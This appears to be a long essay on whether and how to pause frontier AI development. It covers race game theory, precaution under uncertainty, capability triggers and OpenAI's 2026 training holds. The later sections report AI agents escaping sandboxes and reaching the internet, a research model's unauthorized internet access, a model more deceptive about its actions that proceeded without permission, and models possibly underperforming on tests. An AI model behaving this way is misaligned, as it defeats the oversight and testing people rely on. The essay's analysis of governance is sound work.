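Many opponents of a pause argue that no state will keep one, because a state that stops will lose to a state that continues. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, warned that a moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to examine when the opponents' argument holds.

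Their game has two states, one of which may be ahead. Each state chooses once whether to race or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system. A state that pauses takes full precautions, so it never loses control. The payoffs are

- 1 for winning safely
- 1 − W if the rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1
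- −C for both states if either loses control.

Superintelligence differs from most weapons because losing control of it would harm the state that built it as well as its rival. *The Selfish Moratorium*, by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, contrasts it with the atomic bomb, whose builders understood how it worked and expected it to devastate the enemy. The first state to build superintelligence may find that nobody can control it.

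Suppose that the two states are equally capable and that the winner takes everything, so W is 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82% when there is little uncertainty about the technology. Racing is then worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This is less than 0.5 if C is above about 1.6. A state that expects its rival to keep a pause will therefore keep it too if it thinks losing control would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If it expects the rival to race, it will pause only if C is above about 8.9, because pausing would cut its chance of winning to 18%. Between these values, both states would rather pause together than race, but neither wants to pause alone, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause.

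Roussel and colleagues' formulas give lower thresholds if the winner's advantage is smaller or the technology is more uncertain.

| Two equally capable states | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7, little uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

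If one state is well ahead, the two may choose differently. The leader can pause and probably still win, while the state behind may see the leader's caution as its only chance to catch up.

The model shows that racing is not always in a state's interest. But it supports a moratorium less than it seems to, because a "pause" in this game does not stop anyone from building superintelligence. When both states pause, one still wins, but safely. If a real moratorium meant that nobody won, and both states valued that outcome at 0, each would have a reason to break it unless C was above about 5.7.

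The result also depends on both governments believing that racing carries a 15% risk. If a government puts the risk at 1% and expects the same speed advantage from racing, it will keep to a mutual pause only if it thinks losing control would be about 38 times as bad as winning would be good. An official who believes the danger is small may therefore sincerely conclude that a pause is against the national interest.

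In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. These are signs of concern, but they don't establish whether any government fears losing control more than it wants to win. The game also leaves out how states would check that their rivals had stopped. In the range where trust decides the outcome, inspections could matter more than further evidence of danger.

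### Resilience and regulation by use

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments should instead build resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could help software developers use AI to find security flaws before attackers do, protect whistleblowers, and require companies to report incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose trying to keep AI in a few hands, because a single failure could then do much more damage. They expect AI to change society over decades, which would give people time to adapt.

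Resilience measures, such as better computer security in hospitals, easily pass the consistency test because they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves. They also help whether an attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or no AI at all, and they don't require rivals to cooperate. For Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks, in which many small disruptions weaken society, resilience may be better than a pause, because a halt to new models would leave existing ones in use.

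Resilience is much less adequate against extinction or a permanent loss of control, because nobody would be left to recover, or the survivors would be unable to. Building it also takes years, which we may have without a pause if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly. If they are wrong, a pause could provide some of that time. Governments can start building resilience without deciding how fast AI will spread, but they cannot treat it as a less burdensome substitute for a pause until they know which danger they are trying to prevent.

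Another alternative is to regulate AI case by case, with rules for specific applications. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) recommends this approach and argues that general rules based on precaution suit large language models badly. A health regulator could test a system that reads X-rays while leaving translation software alone. A mistaken rule would then affect only one use, and regulators could draw on what they know about hospitals or banks.

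But regulation by use starts only when somebody applies a model to a task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer was involved. Rules for hospitals and banks would not have stopped them. Nor would such rules stop a thief from copying a model's weights or a company from using a dangerous model in its own research. For those dangers, the efficiency test should compare a pause with better security and stricter limits on testing and internal use.

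### The estimates that the weighing needs

A government that wanted to judge whether a particular pause was proportionate would have to estimate or decide all of the following.

| What it must estimate or decide | What it has to go on |
|---|---|
| The chance of catastrophe without a pause | Surveys and forecasts that disagree widely |
| How much safety work would reduce that chance during a pause | Very little, since nobody has measured the rate |
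| Which developers and states would comply | Their incentives, and how well inspectors could detect cheating |
| How careful the others would be | Their published safety policies and past incidents |
| How much computing power and algorithms would improve meanwhile | Past trends, which a pause might change |
| Which benefits a pause would delay, and for how long | Forecasts of medical and economic progress |
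| How a pause would affect other dangers, such as war or pandemics | Mostly historical analogies |
| Whether a pause would end on time or turn into a permanent ban | The terms of the law and the politics around it |
| How well security, resilience or rules for particular uses would work instead | Experience in other fields, and some tests |
| How to weigh lives saved soon against lives saved later, and existing people against future ones | Moral argument |
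| What level of remaining risk is acceptable | Political choice |

Several of these factors affect one another. A longer pause gives researchers more time, but it also gives rivals more reason to cheat and lets more hardware accumulate, so a government cannot estimate the benefit of each extra month separately from its harm. Research could improve many of the estimates, particularly those about compliance and the progress of safety work, but it could not determine how much an old person's chance of a cure should count against a child's chance of growing up.

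## The objection that proportionality only moves the uncertainty

Suppose a government makes each of these estimates as best it can and concludes that a six-month pause is proportionate. A sceptic could point out that the government began without knowing how likely a catastrophe is, and that its conclusion depends on a guess about that likelihood. The shifting objection is that the proportionality test has only moved the uncertainty.

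The objection is best developed in a debate about a different danger, that AI systems might be conscious and suffer. Tom McClelland (2026) presents a dilemma in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*. If we wrongly assume that AI systems feel nothing, we could cause suffering on an industrial scale. If we wrongly assume that they can suffer, we waste resources that could have helped people and animals, and we may hold back useful technology. He takes moral standing to come from sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

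### Four tests and a panel of citizens

McClelland's main example of a precautionary approach comes from the philosopher Jonathan Birch. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) covers unresponsive patients, crabs, lab-grown brain tissue and AI. Birch calls something a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for us to design precautions. He calls something an investigation priority if the evidence falls short of this but more research might change that. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) says he is deliberately replacing the question of whether a system is sentient with the question of which category it belongs in.

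Once something is a candidate, Birch thinks it is negligent not to consider precautions. To decide which precautions are proportionate, he proposes four tests.

1. Permissibility in principle: the measure must be compatible with our shared values. This excludes torture, for example, but not a lockdown, because governments may restrict many rights when they have a good enough reason.
2. Adequacy: the measure must reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, if nothing can, reduce it as much as any permissible option would.
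3. Reasonable necessity: the measure must not impose costs beyond those needed for adequacy. In 2018, the European Union banned three pesticides linked to the collapse of bee colonies, but not all synthetic pesticides.
4. Consistency: the measure must fit with how we treat other risks, including any that the measure creates. This includes Steel's test of the same name.

Birch would have a panel of at least 150 randomly chosen citizens apply these tests, deliberating in small groups for about six days. Experts would tell them how much each option is likely to reduce the risk, and the citizens would decide how much risk is acceptable. Because he accepts that nobody agrees on precise probabilities in these cases, he wants experts to say things like "we have high confidence that this option reduces the risk more than that one".

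He calls the result "a procedure, not a decision rule", and school closures during the pandemic illustrate the difference. Some critics of closures argued that the harm to children was so serious that precaution required keeping schools open. The British government kept them open during the November 2020 lockdown and closed them in January 2021, when a new variant was spreading. A panel applying the four tests could have defended either decision.

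### Why proportionate precaution may be impossible to apply

McClelland argues that this kind of approach fails because of the uncertainty it is supposed to manage. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. We should take precautions for an AI system if the probability that it is sentient exceeds some threshold, and the precautions should be proportionate.
2. To apply this rule, we have to know on which side of the threshold the system falls.
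3. Any estimate of the probability has a large margin of error. Researchers disagree about what counts as a sign of consciousness, how much weight each sign deserves, and whether signs that work for animals mean anything in a machine.
4. With so large a margin, we cannot be confident that the system is on one side of the threshold and not the other.
5. Research is unlikely to reduce the margin much, because consciousness resists scientific explanation in a way that other subjects do not.
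6. We therefore cannot be confident that we are applying the rule correctly.

McClelland laid the groundwork for the third and fifth steps in an earlier paper, *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024). He argues there that the evidence supports neither the view that consciousness needs a biological body nor the view that the right computation is enough, and concludes that we should be agnostic.

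The fourth step requires the margin of error to include the threshold, and even a large margin may not. Mikeda (2026), in *When Should We Protect AI?*, reports that the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long consider a probability of about 1 in 1,000 enough for moral consideration when the possible harm is severe. Someone whose estimates for a system range from 1% to 30% is very uncertain, but all her estimates are above 1 in 1,000, so she can apply Sebo and Long's threshold with confidence. She couldn't do that with a threshold of 10%, because it falls within her range.

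Birch might also reply that he doesn't set a numerical threshold. In his earlier work on animals, *Refining the precautionary framework* (2017), he required at least one statistically significant experiment showing a credible indicator of sentience. For example, an animal might accept a painful stimulus to get something it values, but only if the stimulus is mild. A regulator can check for such an experiment without estimating any probability. But somebody still has to decide which indicators are credible, and that is much harder to do for a machine trained on human writing than for a crab.

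### Moratoria on AI that might be conscious

Not building such systems at all may seem safer. As McClelland reports, Thomas Metzinger proposed a moratorium on developing potentially conscious AI in 2021. A year earlier, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued that we should avoid creating AI systems whose consciousness is uncertain. Under such a rule, we don't need to estimate how likely a system is to be conscious, because any uncertainty is enough to forbid building it.

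McClelland replies that a moratorium would still require us to separate the systems whose consciousness we are certain about from those we are not, and people disagree about that too. Some confidently rule out consciousness in today's language models, while others think the question is open. A moratorium would therefore replace the dispute about which systems are probably conscious with one about which systems we should be uncertain about.

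This argument is weaker than the one against proportionate precaution. If informed people disagree about whether we can rule out consciousness in a language model, its case is uncertain, and the moratorium would cover it. That might be very expensive, but the rule would be clear enough. McClelland could answer that somebody must decide whose doubts count, because otherwise one person's eccentric doubts could bring pocket calculators under the moratorium. That is true, but it is a problem only where serious researchers are few or their credentials are disputed.

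Birch prefers narrower bans. He thinks that if one type of lab-grown brain tissue became a sentience candidate, a moratorium on that type might be appropriate, but not one on all research on lab-grown brain tissue.

### Similar objections from philosophy and law

Lakhany, in *Walking the Tightrope* (2026), makes an objection to Birch that closely resembles McClelland's. Birch wants a framework that people can use whatever theory of consciousness they hold, and he counts as reasonable the view that all living things are conscious. But his criteria exclude plants and single-celled organisms for lack of evidence that is irrelevant on this view, so the uncertainty about consciousness moves into the definition of a candidate for consciousness. Birch could relax the criteria, but then every living thing would be a candidate and the framework would give no guidance, and if he keeps them, he takes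 a side in the dispute he meant to avoid.

The philosopher Colin Klein anticipated part of the problem in commenting on Birch's earlier proposal for animals. Following Steel, he treats the precautionary principle as a norm about which rules to adopt. He expects laws made under it to be coarser than we would hope, and suggests looking to the ethics of studying looted artifacts for the missing detail. For AI, a law requiring "proportionate precautions" could rule out doing nothing about a dangerous model, but it would not settle whether a developer should wait six weeks or six months.

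The objection also has a legal version. De Vries and Francot-Timmermans, in *As Good as It Gets*, contrast precaution with legality, the requirement that a state act only where the law has provided for it. Legality gives people certainty about what the state may do to them, whereas precaution makes uncertainty a basis for action. The precautionary principle is ultimately meant to reduce uncertainty, but they note that acting on it may not do so. Turner and Hartzell made a related complaint that the Wingspread statement does not specify what counts as a threat of harm.

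### From consciousness to catastrophe

McClelland doesn't discuss catastrophic risk. Applying his argument to it is an inference, and parts of the argument transfer better than others.

The disagreement about probabilities also applies to AI, where forecasts of extinction differ by a factor of a hundred or more and can easily fall on both sides of a threshold. His point about moratoria applies too, because a rule that nobody may train a model unless we are certain it is safe would lead to disputes about which models meet that standard. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the scientific debate about AI's threat to humanity is unsettled, and that the threat could therefore, in theory, require precautionary regulation. If so, a government has a reason to consider precautions, but it still needs to know how strong they should be.

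The claim that research won't help applies less well to extinction risk from AI. McClelland bases it on the special difficulty of explaining consciousness, whereas experiments can show whether an AI system can break out of a test environment. The overall probability of extinction is hard to estimate because we have no past cases to count. Researchers can therefore expect to learn a lot about some of the steps toward a catastrophe, even if they never agree on its overall probability.

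### Three thresholds

An invented example shows when the objection succeeds. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 1000 and that credible estimates of its probability run from 0.1% to 10%. Let p be the true probability, c the cost of a precaution and r the fraction of the risk that it removes. If we compare average results, the precaution is worth its cost when

p × r × 1000 > c, or p > c/(1000r)

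A long pause costs 5 and removes a third of the risk. A short waiting period before each release, during which outsiders test the model, costs 0.05 and removes a tenth. The last row of the table shows the result if the waiting period is much less effective.

| Precaution | Cost | Risk removed | Worth it if p exceeds | Result for estimates from 0.1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long pause | 5 | A third | 1.5% | Depends on the estimate |
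| Waiting period | 0.05 | A tenth | 0.05% | Worth it on every estimate |
| Less effective waiting period | 0.05 | A thousandth | 5% | Depends on the estimate |

The objection succeeds against the pause. The pause loses 4.7 on the lowest estimate and gains 28.3 on the highest, and we can't use proportionality to determine which estimate is right.

The objection fails for the waiting period that removes a tenth of the risk, because we are still just as uncertain about p but the uncertainty no longer affects the decision. The objection applies again if the waiting period removes only a thousandth of the risk, because we then have to know whether p is above 5%.

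So we can justify the waiting period without knowing p, provided we know something about r. The waiting period is worth its cost on every estimate of p if it removes at least 5% of the risk. Whether it removes that much is still a guess, and to that extent the objection is right that the uncertainty has moved. But regulators could study this by recording how often outside testers find a dangerous flaw that the developer missed, and whether the developer then fixes it. If fifty waiting periods passed without such a discovery, the claim that they remove a tenth of the risk would look doubtful.

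The range can be disputed too. If we also take seriously a forecaster who puts p at 0.01%, the waiting period does more harm than good on her estimate. However, it would lose only 0.04 if she were right, and it would gain 9.95 if p were 10%. The size of a possible mistake therefore matters, as well as which side of the threshold p is on. Even for the pause, a small error in p makes little difference near the threshold. The pause loses about 0.3 if p is 1.4% and gains about 0.3 if p is 1.6%.

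A precaution can be worth its cost on every estimate and still do too little. If p is 10%, the waiting period reduces it to 9%, which few people would consider adequate protection against a catastrophe. McClelland makes the same point about AI welfare, where the precautionary principle requires only relatively cheap measures but a sentient AI might deserve far more. Adopting the waiting period also does little to settle whether to pause, since it only raises the value of p above which a pause is worth its cost from 1.5% to about 1.7%.

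### Cost-benefit analysis and inaction need a probability too

A defender of precaution can reply that every other approach has the same problem. Cost-benefit analysis uses the same p, and in the example we cannot use it to decide whether to pause either. In *Justifying the precautionary principle with expected net-welfare maximization*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (2017) sees no conflict between the two approaches. He thinks the best justification for precaution is that it maximizes expected net benefit, and that we should be more cautious where the benefits of caution are large compared with its costs. If he is right, anyone who rejects precaution because the probabilities are unknown should reject cost-benefit analysis too.

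Letting developers continue without a pause also depends on an uncertain estimate, because it is the better choice only if p is below 1.5%, and we don't know whether it is. In practice, though, uncertainty often favors those who want to continue. Birch describes how a European scientific panel recommended in 2005 that animal welfare law cover crabs and lobsters, partly because experiments suggested that opiates relieved crabs' pain. The recommendation was not adopted, and other researchers later failed to reproduce the effect in another species of crab. By 2017, different experiments had produced better evidence of sentience, but neither the European Union nor Britain had responded. Evidence is always tentative, so regulators who wait for conclusive evidence will never act. Birch concludes that tentative evidence should lead either to protection or to urgent research with a date for revisiting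 the question.

This reply prevents opponents of a pause from treating uncertainty as an argument for their side. But it doesn't help a government choose, and precaution can be used to support the opposite policy. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) starts from the same ignorance about AI consciousness and concludes that we should prioritize reducing risks to human society. An online essay, *digital minds a cautious precautionary approach*, doubts that wrongly denying AI systems moral standing is obviously worse than wrongly granting it, and recommends building infrastructure instead of campaigning for protective policies. In *The varieties of precaution* (2026), Żuradzki similarly wants Birch to justify, separately for each kind of case, why avoiding missed sentience should take priority.

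Supporters of an AI pause therefore have to argue that mistakenly continuing development would be worse than mistakenly pausing it. Their argument is stronger when the possible harm is extinction than for most other harms, because a government can end an unnecessary pause but nobody can undo an extinction. However, the deaths that Bostrom counts against delay are also irreversible.

### Comparing options without exact probabilities

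Birch's experts don't need exact probabilities to tell a panel that one option reduces the risk more than another. In the example, the pause removes more risk than the waiting period, whatever p is. But if we could choose only one of them, we would also need to know whether p is above about 2.1%, because only then is the pause's extra protection worth its extra cost.

Comparing two options settles the choice between them when one is both cheaper and more effective, much as in Steel's efficiency test. If strict security rules cost 4 and removed half the risk, they would be better than the pause on every estimate. But they would be worth their cost only if p were above 0.8%, so a government choosing between the rules and doing nothing would still have to judge whether p is that high.

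Another option is to have several thresholds instead of one, with modest duties at the lowest. Mikeda proposes levels of evidence for AI consciousness, each with its own obligations. Weak evidence would require a company to document its design decisions and give some thought to the system's welfare. More evidence would require an ethical review, and strong evidence would require full precautionary treatment. For Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, the method requires only light duties, such as documentation and being open with users about the nature of the chatbot's emotional responses.

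Mistakenly choosing a level next to the right one would usually do less damage than a mistake under an all-or-nothing rule. A company might carry out a review it didn't need, but it wouldn't have to shut down a product. But someone still has to distinguish weak evidence from moderate evidence, and there are now several boundaries to dispute. Mikeda acknowledges that combining evidence about different aspects of consciousness into one weighted score would take substantial further work.

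### Letting a fair procedure decide

Suppose the experts tell Birch's panel that p lies between 0.1% and 10% and that they cannot narrow the range. After six days, the citizens vote 90 to 60 for the pause. The vote gives the government a decision and a better claim to have made it fairly, but it doesn't make p any more likely to be above 1.5%.

Moving the uncertainty is less of a failure than it sounds, because part of the disagreement is about values. Whether a remaining risk of 1% is acceptable is one such question, and Birch argues that questions of value should be settled democratically, not left to experts. A citizens' panel could therefore partly address Narayanan and Kapoor's concern that governments will restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs. It couldn't address their complaint that the forecasts are unreliable, since experts would still have to give the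 panel those forecasts or admit that they had none.

The citizens' attitudes to risk would also affect the result. A panel that followed minimax regret would choose the pause, whose largest regret is 4.7, compared with 28.3 for not pausing. A panel that relied on a single best estimate of 1% would reject the pause. Because different forms of risk aversion can lead to different policies, Żuradzki asks Birch to distinguish between them. Extinction risk adds another difficulty, because a panel drawn from one country would be deciding for everyone.

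Whoever writes the list of options also has great influence. Britain's Climate Assembly voted on options chosen by experts, and Birch notes that these apparently left out radical proposals such as the Green Party's carbon tax of £500 a tonne. Some options were too general to give the government much guidance. Almost everyone on the assembly supported better forests, but this left open whether to plant 30 million trees a year or 100 million. A panel on AI might similarly agree that developers should "slow down when models become dangerous". Birch would publish specific options in advance and let outside groups add others.

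In *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator* (2026), Adenitire worries that Birch's search for common ground between people with very different ethical views may leave animals with minimal protection. An AI panel that wanted everyone's agreement might similarly adopt the waiting period and drop the pause. Birch allows a majority to decide, which makes this less likely, but the minority would then have to accept a restriction based on an estimate it rejects.

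### Moving to a question that research can answer

McClelland would keep precaution, but he thinks we have been asking the wrong question, and he illustrates the alternative with sharks. To experience color, a shark would have to both detect color and be conscious of it. We don't know whether sharks are conscious, but we know they lack the cells needed to tell colors apart. We can therefore be confident that they don't experience color, even if we don't know whether they experience anything.

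McClelland applies the same reasoning to suffering. A system can suffer only if it is conscious and has states with valence, which are positive or negative for the system. We may never know whether an AI is conscious, but he thinks we can investigate whether it has states that would feel good or bad if it were. If it has none, it cannot suffer. Some philosophers object that feelings cannot be unconscious. McClelland replies that we only need to identify states that would be pleasant or unpleasant if they were conscious, which doesn't require unconscious feelings to exist.

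McClelland cites research already under way on emotion-like states inside a language model, on whether models will make trade-offs to avoid something described to them as painful, and on which conversations models leave. None of this is conclusive, because a model may be playing a role or repeating patterns from its training data. But he regards these as ordinary scientific difficulties that further research can reduce.

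The new question helps some policies more than others. We can skip precautions for an AI that has no states with valence. If an AI has them, proportionate precaution gives us two unattractive choices. We could protect every such system, possibly including a very large number of machines that feel nothing, or we could go back to estimating the probability of consciousness. McClelland therefore prefers that we avoid creating AI systems with these states. He admits that this would mean giving up a lot if advanced AI needs them, but he puts the burden on critics to prove that it does.

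His own proposal also moves uncertainty from one question to another, but he defends it because the new question is easier to answer. The objection is therefore strongest when a judgement of proportionality replaces one unanswerable question with another, such as replacing "How likely is catastrophe overall?" with "What fraction of that risk would a pause remove?"

### "Could this model cause the harm if it tried?"

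The question about valence may have a parallel in frontier AI. A model will cause a catastrophe only if it is capable of causing one and something leads it to do so, such as its own aims, a user's instructions or an accident. We can't foresee all of those causes, but developers can test much of what a model is capable of by instructing it to attempt harmful tasks or safer substitutes. This parallel is also an inference from McClelland's argument.

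In symbols, if a is the probability that the model is capable of the harm and b is the probability that it causes the harm if it is capable, then

p = a × b

Suppose tests convince us that a, the probability that the model is capable of causing the catastrophe, is at most 0.5%. Then p, the probability of the catastrophe, is also at most 0.5%, even if a capable model would be certain to cause it. That is below the pause's threshold of 1.5%, so we can reject the pause without knowing anything about b, the probability that a capable model would cause the catastrophe. If the tests instead show that the model is definitely capable, p is equal to b. If estimates of b run from 0.1% to 10%, we are as unsure about the pause as we were at the start.

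So capability plays the same part as valence and has the same limitation. A negative result can rule out a precaution, but we can't infer from a positive one how strong the precaution should be. We can infer which harm to guard against. If a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon but cannot evade supervision, there is a case for restricting its help with biology, but less of one for stopping its developer from using it to write software. Birch similarly requires evidence about a sentience candidate to be rich enough for us to design precautions.

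McClelland's solution of not creating the worrying systems would sacrifice much more when the concern is dangerous abilities. He can ask critics to show that useful AI requires states with valence, and they may not be able to. It is much easier to show that useful AI can require dangerous abilities. A model that finds security flaws for a hospital to fix could also find them for an attacker. Banning every model that could cause serious harm would therefore give up many of the benefits, which is a reason to consider limiting who may use such a model and for what.

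Negative results also have to be reliable, and asking what a model could do "if it tried" assumes that we can get it to try. A model might hold back during a test, or the testers might not know how to bring out abilities that users later discover. Birch describes a similar "gaming problem" for sentience, in which a system or its designer learns which signs assessors look for and produces them without the underlying capacity. With dangerous abilities, the incentive is usually to make them seem absent, because a developer who wants to release a model benefits if tests don't detect them.

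Some catastrophes could happen even if no single model could cause them, such as an attack by hundreds of agents working together or the collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulative risk. Developers also can't test for a harm that nobody has thought of. The question about capability works best for sudden harms that we can describe in advance and that would depend mainly on one model.

By the time a test shows that a model is dangerous, the model already exists, and somebody could steal it. Birch's "run-ahead principle" for sentient AI would have regulators prepare for credible future systems as well as current ones. If the principle were applied to dangerous abilities, regulators would ask what the next model could be capable of. Nobody can test a model that hasn't been trained, so regulators would have to extrapolate from earlier models, and some of the uncertainty that testing removed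 would return.

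## Tying a restriction to test results or incidents

With a capability trigger, developers or governments decide in advance how to respond if a model has a dangerous ability. They name the ability, test new models for it, and halt or restrict any model that reaches a stated threshold. When the results arrive, they don't have to estimate the overall probability of a catastrophe.

Many developers have adopted triggers of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies, and most of these policies describe abilities that would pose a severe risk without new protections. An earlier edition found that the policies also set conditions for halting development if those protections were not good enough.

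### Coordinated pausing

A trigger that binds only one company leaves its rivals free to continue. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, published in 2023 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how several developers could all respond to a single test result.

1. Developers or outside organizations test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to design a biological weapon.
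2. When a model fails, which means that it shows the ability, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops building and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the result, directly or through a third party, and pause their work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
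5. Developers resume only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, contracts with a single auditor who tests everyone's models, or a law. The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, though Alaga and Schuett think passing results through a third party might avoid some of the difficulty. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a safety standards body by early 2027. That body might be able to serve as the third party.

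Alaga and Schuett don't define how dangerous an ability has to be, or which models count as similar. They want a very high threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but they also want to avoid missing dangerous models. They call the right balance an open question. They cite a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", which is easy to agree with when "sufficiently" is left undefined.

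Whoever sets the threshold therefore still has to judge whether the restriction is proportionate, in line with the shifting objection. But it helps to make that judgement early, because people can then weigh the costs before they know whose model will fail and before a company has planned an expensive launch.

That advantage disappears if the company can change its commitment later. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But the commitment is now weakest when several companies are closely matched,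 as Amodei says they are in the American industry. Anthropic did delay its next pretraining run in November, so it will sometimes stop without a firm commitment.

### Pausing now or after a failed test

Some campaigners want an immediate pause and think a trigger would come too late. Supporters of a conditional pause reply that researchers learn more from more capable models, which is also why Bostrom would do most of the waiting after AGI exists. They expect wider support for a rule against building systems that tests have shown to be dangerous, especially since no one would have to stop what they are already doing. Governments may also be willing to keep a later pause in place for longer if the evidence of danger keeps growing.

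An immediate pause is simpler to explain and harder to evade than one triggered by test results or incidents. A company can train a model to do badly on a particular test, but it can't easily hide that it is still training frontier models. Governments also often need years to negotiate a treaty. If a model's test results met the condition for a pause in 2028 and negotiations began only then, the pause might not start until the 2030s.

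The point about timing is a reason to agree on a pause early. Governments could negotiate the whole arrangement now and have it take effect only when a model fails a test. The choice between a conditional pause and an immediate one then depends mostly on how reliable the tests are. If they catch nine dangerous models in ten, a conditional pause offers at most nine-tenths of the protection of an immediate one, while letting developers continue with harmless models. The protection may be lower because a model can do harm, or a thief can copy it, before testing is finished. If the tests catch only half of the dangerous models, the case for waiting is much weaker.

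### OpenAI's holds in 2026

Last year's version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a threshold called High and a more serious one called Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

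- without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that use them
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when somebody gives it only a general goal.

On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model GPT-6 Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation, and OpenAI released the model two days later.

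That was one of several holds between July and September, and they had different causes.

| What set off the hold | What OpenAI stopped | How the hold ended |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks (reported in July) | Internal access to the model | OpenAI restored limited access after adding tests and monitoring |
| The Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might be Critical (announced in August) | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Most training resumed after two weeks, and the largest run restarted on August 28 |
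| Inability to rule out that Astra was Critical (August 7) | Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements | Gradually, as OpenAI upgraded each environment |
| A research model's unauthorized internet access (September) | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Training resumed on October 1 |
| Poor results for GPT-6.1 Astra in alignment tests (September) | The release of that model | OpenAI canceled the release |

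Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for the August measures, so we can't tell whether either alone would have been enough.

The September halt lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped from closed environments and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before resuming training. Randall's argument supports pauses like this one, which produced evidence that the company would otherwise have lacked. But OpenAI disclosed the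 restart only on October 23, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports, so the public could not judge whether the repairs were good enough before training resumed. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them that it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

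The decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra was different because it concerned the model's behavior rather than its abilities. Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. The model also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the cancellation as a normal business decision because the model would not have been good for users. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that its customers wanted.

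### What reaching the threshold required

Astra reached OpenAI's highest threshold and still went on sale, because the framework requires adequate safeguards at that level, not a permanent halt. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access later for people who defend computer systems. The company concluded that these and other safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

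One of those safeguards is the model's refusal to help attackers. In tests where people tried to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI also uses software that detects abuse and applies stricter limits to high-risk accounts, so an attack that gets past the refusals may still fail. But the company had to decide how much remaining risk was acceptable, and it could not determine that from the fact that Astra had crossed the capability threshold.

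The shifting objection applies in full here. The test reduced the uncertainty about whether Astra could carry out serious attacks, but the decision to release it then depended on how well the safeguards would work against people who had not yet tried to defeat them.

### Danger demonstrated and danger not ruled out

Between August 7 and September 1, OpenAI had evidence that Astra might be Critical but had not concluded that it was. It restricted the work immediately because it couldn't rule the danger out. If its framework had required action only on demonstrated danger, OpenAI would not have had to add any new safeguards during those 25 days.

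An invented example shows how the same test result can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it can break into more than 10% of well-protected systems. Testers try it on a random sample of these systems and want to be 95% confident in any conclusion. The table gives the number of successful break-ins that would support each conclusion.

| Systems tested | Danger ruled out | Neither | Danger demonstrated |
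|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Impossible | 0 to 4 | 5 or more |
| 100 | 0 to 4 | 5 to 15 | 16 or more |

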